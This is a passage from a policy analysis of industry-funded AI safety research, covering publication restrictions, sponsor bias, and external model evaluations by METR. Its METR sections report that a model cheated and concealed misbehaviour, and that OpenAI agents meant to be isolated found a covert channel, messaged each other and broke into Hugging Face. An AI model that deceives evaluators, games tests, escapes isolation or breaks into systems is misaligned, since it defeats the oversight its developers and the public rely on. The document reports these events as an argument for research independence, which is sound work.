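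Teaching is especially at risk when a centre's NSF funding ends. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* warns that many or most of a centre's education programmes are likely to end unless the university and industry keep supporting them. Some become part of the university's ordinary teaching, while others depend on supplementary grants that stop at the same time. This is discouraging for AI safety, because basic research and training are two of the main reasons to set up a consortium at a university.

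NSF's smaller cooperative research centres rely on company fees from the start, so they have less public money to lose. *Older Centers Aided by NSF Working Well*, Turkington's early account of the programme, reports that NSF had spent $20 million on it since 1978 and industry $86 million. She lists academic independence among the keys to a centre's success, along with an attractive research agenda, tough management and closeness to the companies that pay. Her account suggests that companies will support university research they do not fully control, at least when they expect to use the results.

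A safety centre could not rely on this as much. Once government funding ends, a centre that depends on membership fees has to keep its members, and a member can cancel more easily than it can dispute a finding. A centre might survive for decades by building useful tools and avoiding unwelcome questions, so its age would be a poor measure of its value to the public.

Fourteen American chipmakers formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compares the members' research spending with that of other American chipmakers, and estimates that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year.

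This was not necessarily a failure, because companies that share results do not each have to pay for the same experiments and can learn as much for less money. But Irwin and Klenow saw that this weakened the case for a subsidy, since members would have good reason to pay for a consortium that saved them money. Federal funding ended in 1996, and the members did keep SEMATECH going. It later admitted foreign companies and lasted for almost two more decades. Self-selection could have distorted the estimate, but SEMATECH's survival without federal funding fits it well.

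Frontier developers could save money in the same way by building safety tests or security tools together. If a government paid half the cost, the developers might cut their own safety budgets by a similar amount, so the subsidy agreement would need to set a minimum for each member's own safety spending. Studies that might delay a product would save the members nothing, so a government that wants such work to last would have to fund it permanently or endow it.

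### Doctoral students at Meta's Paris laboratory

The clearest view of company-hosted doctorates in AI comes from FAIR Paris, a laboratory that Meta opened in 2015. *The effects of Meta FAIR on human capital* (2025), by the economic consultancy Asterès, explains that the laboratory's doctoral students have Cifre contracts and spend the three years of their thesis there. Asterès used public LinkedIn and ResearchGate profiles to trace 123 researchers and doctoral students who had worked at the laboratory.

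Asterès' *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* covers a group that included 64 doctoral students, 42 of whom had finished. About 26 of those graduates (62%) worked outside Meta. Most of the people who left the laboratory, including senior researchers, joined other major AI organisations in Paris, and nine went to Mistral AI. Of all former members, 93% were still in France.

Students hosted by a company can also become its competitors. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists two of Mistral's founders, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, as former doctoral or research students at Facebook. The French government subsidises Cifre to strengthen research in French companies, so it must count this as a success. But a host cannot keep everything its students learn. If these two had been trained in safety, they might have taken their methods to a rival developer.

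But these figures provide little information about safety. Asterès sorted people by their position on joining, current employer and location, but not by the subject of their work, so a graduate at Mistral might be testing models for dangerous abilities or making them faster. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show where the same students would have gone after an ordinary doctorate, and it does not cover the laboratory's effect on academic research. FAIR Paris was also unusually open, publishing widely and releasing tools that other researchers use, such as the image model DINOv2. Students at a more secretive developer might leave with fewer publications and find it harder to move to a university.

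### More expertise inside, or fewer critics outside?

On a hopeful reading of these careers, the consortium puts people with safety training inside the companies that build AI systems. They can spot a problem early and fix it without waiting for a regulator, and they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. On a less hopeful one, the consortium uses public money to turn future independent critics into employees, and the university loses someone who might have spent the next thirty years checking the company's claims.

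The Danish and French figures fit both readings, since graduates would go to companies under either one, but they suggest some limits to the hopeful reading. Most Danish graduates held specialist posts and only 8% were managers, so they probably had more influence on technical methods than on what the company decided to sell. A safety specialist in a similar position could improve a test, but someone else would decide whether a bad result should stop a release. An ordinary industrial doctorate also doesn't oblige the company to keep the graduate on safety work.

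How much universities lose depends on what the students would have done otherwise. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and they follow the Danish pattern, so that 10 end up in university research and teaching. If all 100 would otherwise have taken conventional doctorates, 30 would have done so, and universities lose 20 researchers. If all 100 would have gone straight into companies without a doctorate, universities gain 10. Universities come out behind if more than a third of the students would otherwise have taken a conventional doctorate. (This assumes that the rest would never have become academics, and that the programme itself causes the whole difference between 10 and 30.)

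In AI the loss might be smaller, because companies also hire many people with conventional doctorates. If only 15 of every 100 conventional graduates would have stayed in universities, the largest possible loss falls from 20 to 5. The French survey cannot show whether Cifre students had always preferred industry or changed their minds while working with a company, because it asked about career plans at the end of the thesis, after they had spent three years there.

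Recruitment rules probably make a difference. Danish students had worked for nearly four years on average before they started, and Oxford Research suspects that many took a doctorate with a company that already employed them. Cifre excludes anyone who has worked for the host for more than nine months, and its students most often start at 24 or 25. A safety programme on the French model would be more likely to recruit people who would otherwise have done an ordinary doctorate. One on the Danish model could take more of its students from the developers' existing staff. Universities would lose fewer future critics that way, but the students would start with closer ties to the company whose systems they were supposed to examine.

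## What can participants not publish?

Researchers in a consortium can usually publish eventually, but a sponsor can often review the paper first, delay it for months and remove information. In a 2008 German survey, 41% of academics with company funding said that outside funding had led to a partial or complete ban on publishing, compared with 7% of those whose outside funding came from elsewhere. Government funders restrict publication too. External testers of frontier AI models work under similar terms, and OpenAI has had the legal right to block publication of some of their conclusions.

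### What the clauses allow

Five kinds of clause limit publication, and one contract can contain all of them. A confidentiality clause applies from the first day and covers information that the company lets researchers use but not pass on, such as training data, design details or records of how people use a model. A finding can also be confidential. If a team learns from a company's private logs that a model misled its users, the team may be unable to report this without revealing what was in the logs.

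In pre-publication review, the company reads a draft before it goes to a journal. This can improve the paper, since the company's engineers know the system and may catch mistakes. The company also learns of any unfavorable findings before they are published.

The usual reason for a longer delay is that a sponsor wants time to apply for a patent first. In Europe, inventors who describe an invention in public normally lose the right to patent it, and in the United States they have only a year after publication to apply.

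Another clause lets the sponsor delete confidential information from the draft. Readers of a chemistry paper would still learn that a catalyst works if its exact recipe were deleted, but outsiders could not check an AI safety result if the paper omitted the model version or the rate at which a safeguard failed. The French template for Cifre doctorates forbids cuts that destroy a paper's scientific value, but somebody still has to decide which cuts do that.

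If a sponsor has a veto, researchers can't publish without its agreement. A contract that sets no limit on publication delays can have the same effect. *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010) gives an example from Stanford, where four companies that sponsored energy research had 60 days to review each paper for patentable inventions, and the contract didn't limit how long publication could be delayed after that.

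Washburn examined ten American contracts between energy companies and universities, worth $833 million over ten years. Nine affirmed the university's right to publish, but none kept to the 60-day limit on delays that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, generally recommends. A Colorado centre let its sponsors hold papers back for up to 210 days, and one contract gave Chevron up to a year, even for student theses. Washburn is a critic of these deals, and her evidence shows what the contracts allowed companies to do, not what they did. Even so, how much a right to publish protects researchers depends on how long the contract lets sponsors delay publication.

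Delays matter more in AI than in most fields because companies replace their models quickly. The American non-profit METR, which tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI launched a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, 69 days later. With even a 60-day delay, METR's findings would have described OpenAI's latest model for only nine days. With the 18-month delay that the French template allows for patents, they would have appeared more than a year after Astra's launch.

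### How often researchers meet these limits

*Delay and secrecy*, by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, cites several earlier counts of clauses that restrict publication. Cohen and colleagues reported in 1998 that 53% of university-industry research centres in the United States let companies delay papers and 35% let them delete information. In a 2006 study of 130 French public laboratories, Goddard and Isabelle found that 55% accepted clauses on delay and 53% accepted clauses that let a partner suppress information. In a 1990s survey of 210 life-science companies by Blumenthal and colleagues, 58% said they typically required researchers to keep information confidential for more than six months. The figures are old, and most count what contracts permit, so they may include companies that had the right to delete information but never used it.

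In the German survey, researchers reported whether their own funding from public or private sponsors had led to a complete ban on publishing, a partial ban, or a delay under a contract. The Centre for European Economic Research ran the survey online in 2008 among people with doctorates at universities and public research institutes. Czarnitzki and colleagues used 1,060 of the responses. The average respondent was about 50 and 84% had tenure, so most were senior. Of the 856 with outside funding, 341 had at least some from industry.

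Half of the researchers with company funding reported no restriction on publishing, 9% reported a delay and 41% reported a partial or complete ban. Among the 515 researchers without company funding, 85% reported no restriction, 7% a delay and 7% a ban.

The 41% is a share of researchers, not papers, and a researcher who had published freely for years could answer yes because of a single project. Respondents also did not say which sponsor was responsible. Companies supplied only 28% of the average industry-group researcher's outside funding, so some of the bans may have come from public sponsors.

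The researchers with company funding also included more engineers (38%, compared with about 10% of the others), and engineers reported more publication bans whoever funded them. The study's averages make it possible to calculate the rates separately.

| Reported a partial or complete ban | With company money | With other outside money only |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 41% | 7% |
| Engineers | 60% | 31% |
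| Researchers in other fields | 30% | 5% |
| Researchers at universities | 31% | 7% |

The gap is large in every row, although the 31% for engineers without company money is based on only about 50 people. The rate was highest at the Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research. About 30 of the 40 researchers there with company money reported a ban. For a consortium based at universities, 31% is a better guide than 41%.

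Czarnitzki and colleagues also estimated that, for an average researcher, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of outside money that comes from companies raised the chance of a delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7%. They adjusted for field, institution, seniority, publications, patents and budget size.

Self-selection could explain part of this, because researchers who care little about publishing may be readier to accept a sponsor's terms. Czarnitzki and colleagues addressed this in two ways, first by modelling who gets outside funding and who then faces restrictions, while allowing the same unrecorded traits to affect both. Such a model works best with a variable that affects funding but not restrictions, and they used age and sex. The estimated effect of company money fell by 18% but remained statistically significant. However, this corrects for who takes any outside money, and the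 bigger worry is who chooses companies over public funders.

Their second method addressed that choice, using 542 researchers who had applied to a European Union research programme. Applicants who thought the EU's reviewers lacked transparency might turn to companies for money without being more secretive by nature. Czarnitzki and colleagues used this opinion, along with the researcher's sex, to predict how much company money each person had. Company money again appeared to increase restrictions, but the estimate is very imprecise because these two facts predicted company money poorly (the F-statistic, a measure of their strength, was 5.3, and economists usually want at least 10). Czarnitzki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved cause and effect. I would be surprised if company money had no effect, given how many contracts provide for restrictions, but the size of the effect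 is uncertain.

Group leaders and people with many publications were less likely to report restrictions. Czarnitzki and colleagues suggest that these people value openness more and can negotiate better terms. A doctoral student in a company has little power to negotiate for openness, since the thesis depends on the company's goodwill.

### Why students may not feel the loss

*Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (Behrens and Gray, 2001) examined how industry sponsorship affects graduate students, including the climate for academic freedom. It found no sign that sponsorship harmed the students' experience or results.

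Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. A German professor who reported one partial ban in several years of work might still have been content with the sponsor. A student who waits three months for a company to approve a paper may use the time to write the next chapter, and one who plans to work in industry may not mind leaving out a table of data. Students who would mind such restrictions can also avoid company projects.

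Deleting a finding often does the most harm to the people who would have read it, and neither study covered them. If a company removes evidence that its product fails in hot weather, the student may still graduate on time and get a good job, while customers and rival scientists never learn of the fault. The lack of harm to students is reassuring for those recruiting them, but it is weak evidence that the public record is complete.

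The kind of project probably matters too. In a Danish doctoral dissertation, *The Production and Public Dissemination of Scientific Knowledge in University-Industry Projects*, Ryan (2021) points out that most research has looked only at the average effect of working with industry. Ryan cites Perkmann and Walsh (2009), who argued that projects meant to generate knowledge usually lead to papers, while commercial projects seldom produce findings of academic interest. When they do, the company is more likely to want to keep them secret. An academic can therefore publish many papers and still be unable to publish the result that matters most to a sponsor's competitors.

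An average could hide the same problem in AI safety. If a company and a university published nine papers on training methods but withheld a tenth on a dangerous failure, their partnership would look very open to anyone counting papers.

### Governments hold findings back too

McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers who had run trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking and drug use. They found 208 trials published between 2007 and 2016 and received answers about 104 of them. They asked whether a funder had done any of seven things, such as delaying the results until after an election, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit the researchers. Of the 98 researchers who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one.

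Of the 18 researchers who reported suppression, nine had funding from government bodies whose main work was not research, such as ministries, health departments and local councils. These nine were 28% of the researchers with that kind of funding. Another five had funding from dedicated public research agencies, or 19% of the researchers funded that way. Three had several kinds of funder, and one had a paper that did not name its funder. No researcher funded only by industry or only by a charity reported suppression.

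The survey does not establish that companies interfere less than governments. The answers covered only about 30 trials with industry, charitable or mixed funding, and the difference between the two kinds of government funder could easily be chance. McCrabb and colleagues also found their researchers through published papers, so they would have missed any trial whose funder had blocked all publication. The true rate of suppression could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the people who did not reply had experienced it, to 59%, if all of them had.

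Other evidence also implicates governments. McCrabb and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 21% of public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. They also describe a British case, from an inquiry by the former judge Stephen Sedley, in which Parliament made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed them.

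Ministries have a political stake in the policies they test, much as companies have a commercial stake in their products. A government that has promoted a national AI company, or bought its systems for the army, would have its own reasons to dislike a bad result. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee that a consortium's researchers can publish, and it may only give them a second sponsor to satisfy.

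### What outsiders may publish about frontier models

METR provides the best evidence on AI because it describes its terms with developers in unusual detail. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access that ordinary customers do not have, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers). In return, METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The same condition applied to METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

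In practice, the approval seems to have restricted METR fairly little. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts to the earlier GPT-5 report as details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report.

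But METR also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A university would be in much the same position if it relied on a sponsor's promise to use its powers reasonably. The sponsor may keep that promise for years and then break it over a finding that could stop a product launch. Giving a communications team a say is also odd if the only purpose is to protect technical secrets.

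METR had better terms earlier in 2026, in the pilot with several companies that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the publication, but they could redact non-public information, and METR did not promise to mark every redaction. Any company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its information. This may matter more than the redactions, because if the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is, and readers would not know that any had left.

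The hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, led to a harder test. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages and broke into the site. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help them read about 1,300 records of the agents' work. OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and supply more data.

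OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one for intellectual property reasons, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because the investigators had seen the missing material and could judge what readers lost.

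METR also disclosed a pressure that would not appear in any contract. It depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate in future. It acknowledged that this concern affected some judgements during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. Even without that help, METR would have depended on OpenAI for permission to look inside the next model.

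Limits on scope can hide more than deletions can. METR's report could be accurate and still leave out events that would change a reader's view of OpenAI. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI covered the wider story in its own report, which METR did not see before publication. Senator Blumenthal's office then wrote to OpenAI (2026) about the discovery of nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents over several weeks. The senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside audit.

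### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's own staff also risk losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke the company's rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations. OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or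 the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three researchers disputed this in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the press.

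Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. OpenAI may have had good evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing the same sensitive information or its employees' private affairs. Or it may have used a broad rule against people who had become inconvenient. The three cases may not have the same explanation, since the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard were quite different.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The letter describes colleagues as "afraid to speak", and employees who don't know what was allowed may share less with outside researchers. Nobody has measured how common this is. In an earlier complaint about OpenAI, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

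In a consortium, this lesson applies mostly to doctoral students and staff on loan. A university can defend an academic's right to publish, but a student on a company contract is also the company's employee. The French template protects the thesis defence, but it would be of limited use to a student who lost access to the company's systems halfway through the research.

### Telling danger from embarrassment

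Some secrecy in AI safety is justified. A paper that showed how to make a model give working instructions for a dangerous virus could help someone make that virus. If researchers find a security flaw that lets strangers take over an AI agent, they should tell the developer first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the flaw. Researchers also have a personal stake in deciding what to publish, since a dramatic result can greatly advance their careers.

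Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, and they would share very little if every visitor could publish their designs. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details, and it attributes several cuts in the Hugging Face report to intellectual property rather than public safety. But protecting a trade secret mainly benefits its owner, so it justifies less secrecy than a danger to the public does, and protecting a company's reputation doesn't justify any.

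But one paragraph can involve all of these. Suppose a university team tries 1,000 requests for help with dangerous biology, and a model's safeguards fail on 300 of them. The wording of the successful requests is dangerous, and the design of the safeguards may be a trade secret. The 30% failure rate is embarrassing, but it is neither dangerous nor a trade secret. A developer that wanted to protect the public would remove the requests and leave the failure rate. A developer that would have published a 1% failure rate cannot credibly claim that a 30% rate is too dangerous to publish.

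The timing of a restriction can also suggest the reason for it. There is much less reason to withhold a security flaw once the developer has fixed it, though instructions for a weapon may need to stay secret indefinitely. A delay that ends just after a product launch or an election looks more like a way to protect the sponsor.

Readers can't apply these tests without seeing the deleted text, and the developer, who can see it, has a stake in the answer. A government security agency would often be the best judge of whether a passage is dangerous, and might be the only body with the right biologists and clearances, but the British alcohol case shows why it should not also decide whether the finding is politically convenient. METR's work suggests a more promising arrangement. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses a risk report by Anthropic, and the reviewers had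 access to a version that included five passages missing from the public one. An outsider with such access can tell the public whether a cut hides something important without revealing the deleted text. For the public to believe the outsider when the answer is awkward, the outsider would need to be free to publish it without the developer's approval, and to have income and future access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

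## Does company money change what is studied and found?

Company money changes research, usually without anyone falsifying data. In medicine, which has the best evidence, sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. A company can also influence which questions get funded, which researchers prosper and who may see the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies already do all of this. There is less evidence on AI, and most of it is counts of papers and citations, which reveal little about bias.

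### What drug trials show about results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 17% to 37%. If 40 out of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 51 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference either way.

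The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Checking only for sloppy methods would therefore have missed the bias. But companies may test better drugs, or compare them with weaker rivals, and Cochrane's figures do not separate these choices from distorted results.

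*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing different sponsors' trials of the same drugs. Wyeth, for example, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics between 1969 and 2015, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drugs were compared in a trial without that company.

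Selective publication explains most of this gap. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which leaves a public record of a trial even if its results are never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals do not usually require registration for research on technology.

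Company money may matter less than the control that comes with it. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared similar trials with and without company funding. Overall, company funding made no clear difference to the size of the reported benefit. But some of the eight studies looked specifically at trials in which the funder might have influenced the design, analysis or reporting, and those trials exaggerated benefits by 12% on average (range 3% to 21%).

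Nejstgaard and colleagues want this result confirmed, and it may not hold. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of those trials suggests that company-funded trials in general exaggerate benefits by about 10%. If the earlier distinction holds, a consortium could take a sponsor's money fairly safely as long as it kept the sponsor out of the design and analysis.

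These percentages do not carry over to AI, where researchers probably have more freedom to choose methods that favor the funder. A drug trial follows a written protocol and measures standard outcomes, but people who test an AI model can choose the prompts, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar choice in Twitter's study of its crowd-sourced fact-checks. Twitter's researchers measured how people responded to a misleading post after a note appeared on it, and found a meaningful effect. But most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared, so measuring total sharing would have led to a very different conclusion.

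### How honest research can mislead

In 2017 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, two philosophers of science, modelled industrial selection, in which a sponsor biases a field through its choice of whom to fund. In their model, this requires that scientists use different methods and that the system rewards productive scientists. The scientists the sponsor funds can publish more, which brings them students, posts and further grants, so their methods spread.

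Holman and Bruner's main example comes from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent. Their methods typically measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, not whether patients lived longer. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

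Suppose 100 laboratories test AI models for the same fault, and each publishes one study a year. Half use a method that finds the fault 60% of the time, and the other half use one that finds it 20% of the time. A sponsor who prefers the second method pays for enough extra staff to double the output of the laboratories using it, and later pays to double their output again.

| Invented example | Studies with the 60% method | Studies with the 20% method | Studies that report the fault | Share |
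|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Output doubled | 50 | 100 | 50 of 150 | 33% |
| Doubled again | 50 | 200 | 70 of 250 | 28% |

Nobody has been dishonest, and the number of studies that report the fault has risen from 40 to 70. But a regulator who asks what most of the research finds will get a more reassuring answer each time. Sorting the studies by method would show what had happened, because each method finds the fault as often as before. It would not show which method is right. The sponsor may sincerely believe that it has improved the literature, and it would be right if the 60% method raises false alarms.

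Government money can make the problem worse. Suppose the sponsor has doubled the second group's output, and the government then matches the sponsor's contribution, as the French ministry has proposed for joint laboratories. This pays for another 50 studies in the same laboratories, and the share of studies that report the fault falls from 33% to 30%. If the government spent the same money on the first group, the share would return to 40%. Awarding public grants on past output would also favour laboratories that a sponsor had already helped. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that industry-funded researchers may have this advantage when they apply for government money.

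### Which questions get asked, and by whom

Sponsors can also influence research by choosing which questions to fund, without changing the findings. Coca-Cola funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, so this research could be sound and even important while drawing attention away from sugar and cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same tactic in company-backed studies that attribute the harms of social media to users' behaviour rather than to its design.

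Companies also have far more money for such work than governments do. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for misinformation research totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's spending had nothing to do with social harms, but 0.6% of the $43.8 billion would have matched the grant total.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this influence in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A paper had an industry tie if, in the previous three to five years (depending on the journal's disclosure rules), at least one author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from one of them, or written a paper with its staff. About 49% of the papers had a tie, but readers could find a sign of one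 in only 20%.

The definition is broad. A paper counts if just one of its ten authors has a company tie, and a joint paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject is enough to count as a tie. However, public records miss a lot of company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers for the journals and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

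If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers on each topic would have had them. This was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tested how individuals respond to false headlines, and scarce in research on the dynamics of whole platforms.

This fits the idea that companies prefer research on users to research on their own products, but doesn't prove it. Academics who already liked experiments on individuals may simply have found companies easier to work with. Ties were also no rarer than average in research on mental health, an awkward subject for a social media company.

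Company support was concentrated among a small group of authors. Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had a company tie, and a tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Among the 80 academic editors, who help decide what others can publish, 34% had one. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies choosing researchers who were already successful, as they do in British engineering. The figures do not show whether the support or the success came first.

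### Social Science One and the control of data

Soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the American academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to help researchers get access to company data. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) argue that a company will not give any one researcher both full access to its data and freedom to publish without its approval. Employees and consultants get the access, while outside academics keep the freedom to publish.

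King and Persily proposed to divide these rights between two groups. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside the company and give up the right to publish from it. They would decide which data could answer which questions, and choose outside researchers to receive those data and publish freely. If Facebook withheld something it had promised, the senior group had to announce this publicly. Eight charitable foundations with very different politics provided the money jointly, so none came from Facebook.

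The design protected the researchers from the influence of Facebook's money, but they still depended on the company for data. They waited almost two years for it, and several papers had already appeared when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the relevant users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Facebook did this deliberately, but nobody outside the company had another source to check the data against. A pooled fund for AI safety would have the same weakness if a developer supplied the only records of how people used its model.

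A second project gave academics a more direct role. For the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with a team of academics on 17 planned papers about Facebook, Instagram and politics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours watching meetings and interviewing people. Wagner, who called the arrangement "independence by permission", stood by his judgement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others.

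It is not entirely clear how much of the research Meta controlled. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta had to approve every experimental design. Wagner, however, writes that the academics controlled the designs and the interpretation, but that Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. For instance, they could switch off Facebook's ranking of posts and see what happened, but they could not build and test a ranking that might reduce polarisation.

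The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted network data, which shows who followed whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

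Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The advice was reasonable, because experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But it meant the first headlines were about how little Facebook seemed to matter. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, then said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right.

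### The emergency measures

The most serious dispute concerns an experiment on Facebook that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Some users saw posts in chronological order, while others kept Facebook's usual ranking. Untrustworthy sources made up a 41% smaller share of what people saw under the usual ranking, so it appeared to protect them from misinformation.

During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation about the election, but the published paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than usual from election day, 3 November, until the following March.

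If the measures had reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, and had not affected the other feed, the normal gap between the two would have been about 22% instead of 41%. This rough calculation probably overstates the correction, because the experiment began nearly six weeks before the drop. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Still, readers who wanted to know how Facebook's ranking worked in an ordinary month could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

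Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret and compare Meta to a factory that fits filters only while its pollution is being measured. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta was trying to limit false claims of election fraud, and nothing suggests it was trying to improve the study's results. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner said Facebook had announced the change publicly, but the research team had not discussed it much. The researchers who ran the experiment replied that they had compared the timed feed only with the ranking in use at the time, that their paper had warned of this, and that their overall conclusions stood.

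Meta had no right to approve the papers before publication, so a ban on vetoes would not have prevented the problem. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its platform. An AI developer could cause the same confusion by adjusting a model's safeguards halfway through an outside test, even for good reasons, so testers would need to know which version they were using and when it changed.

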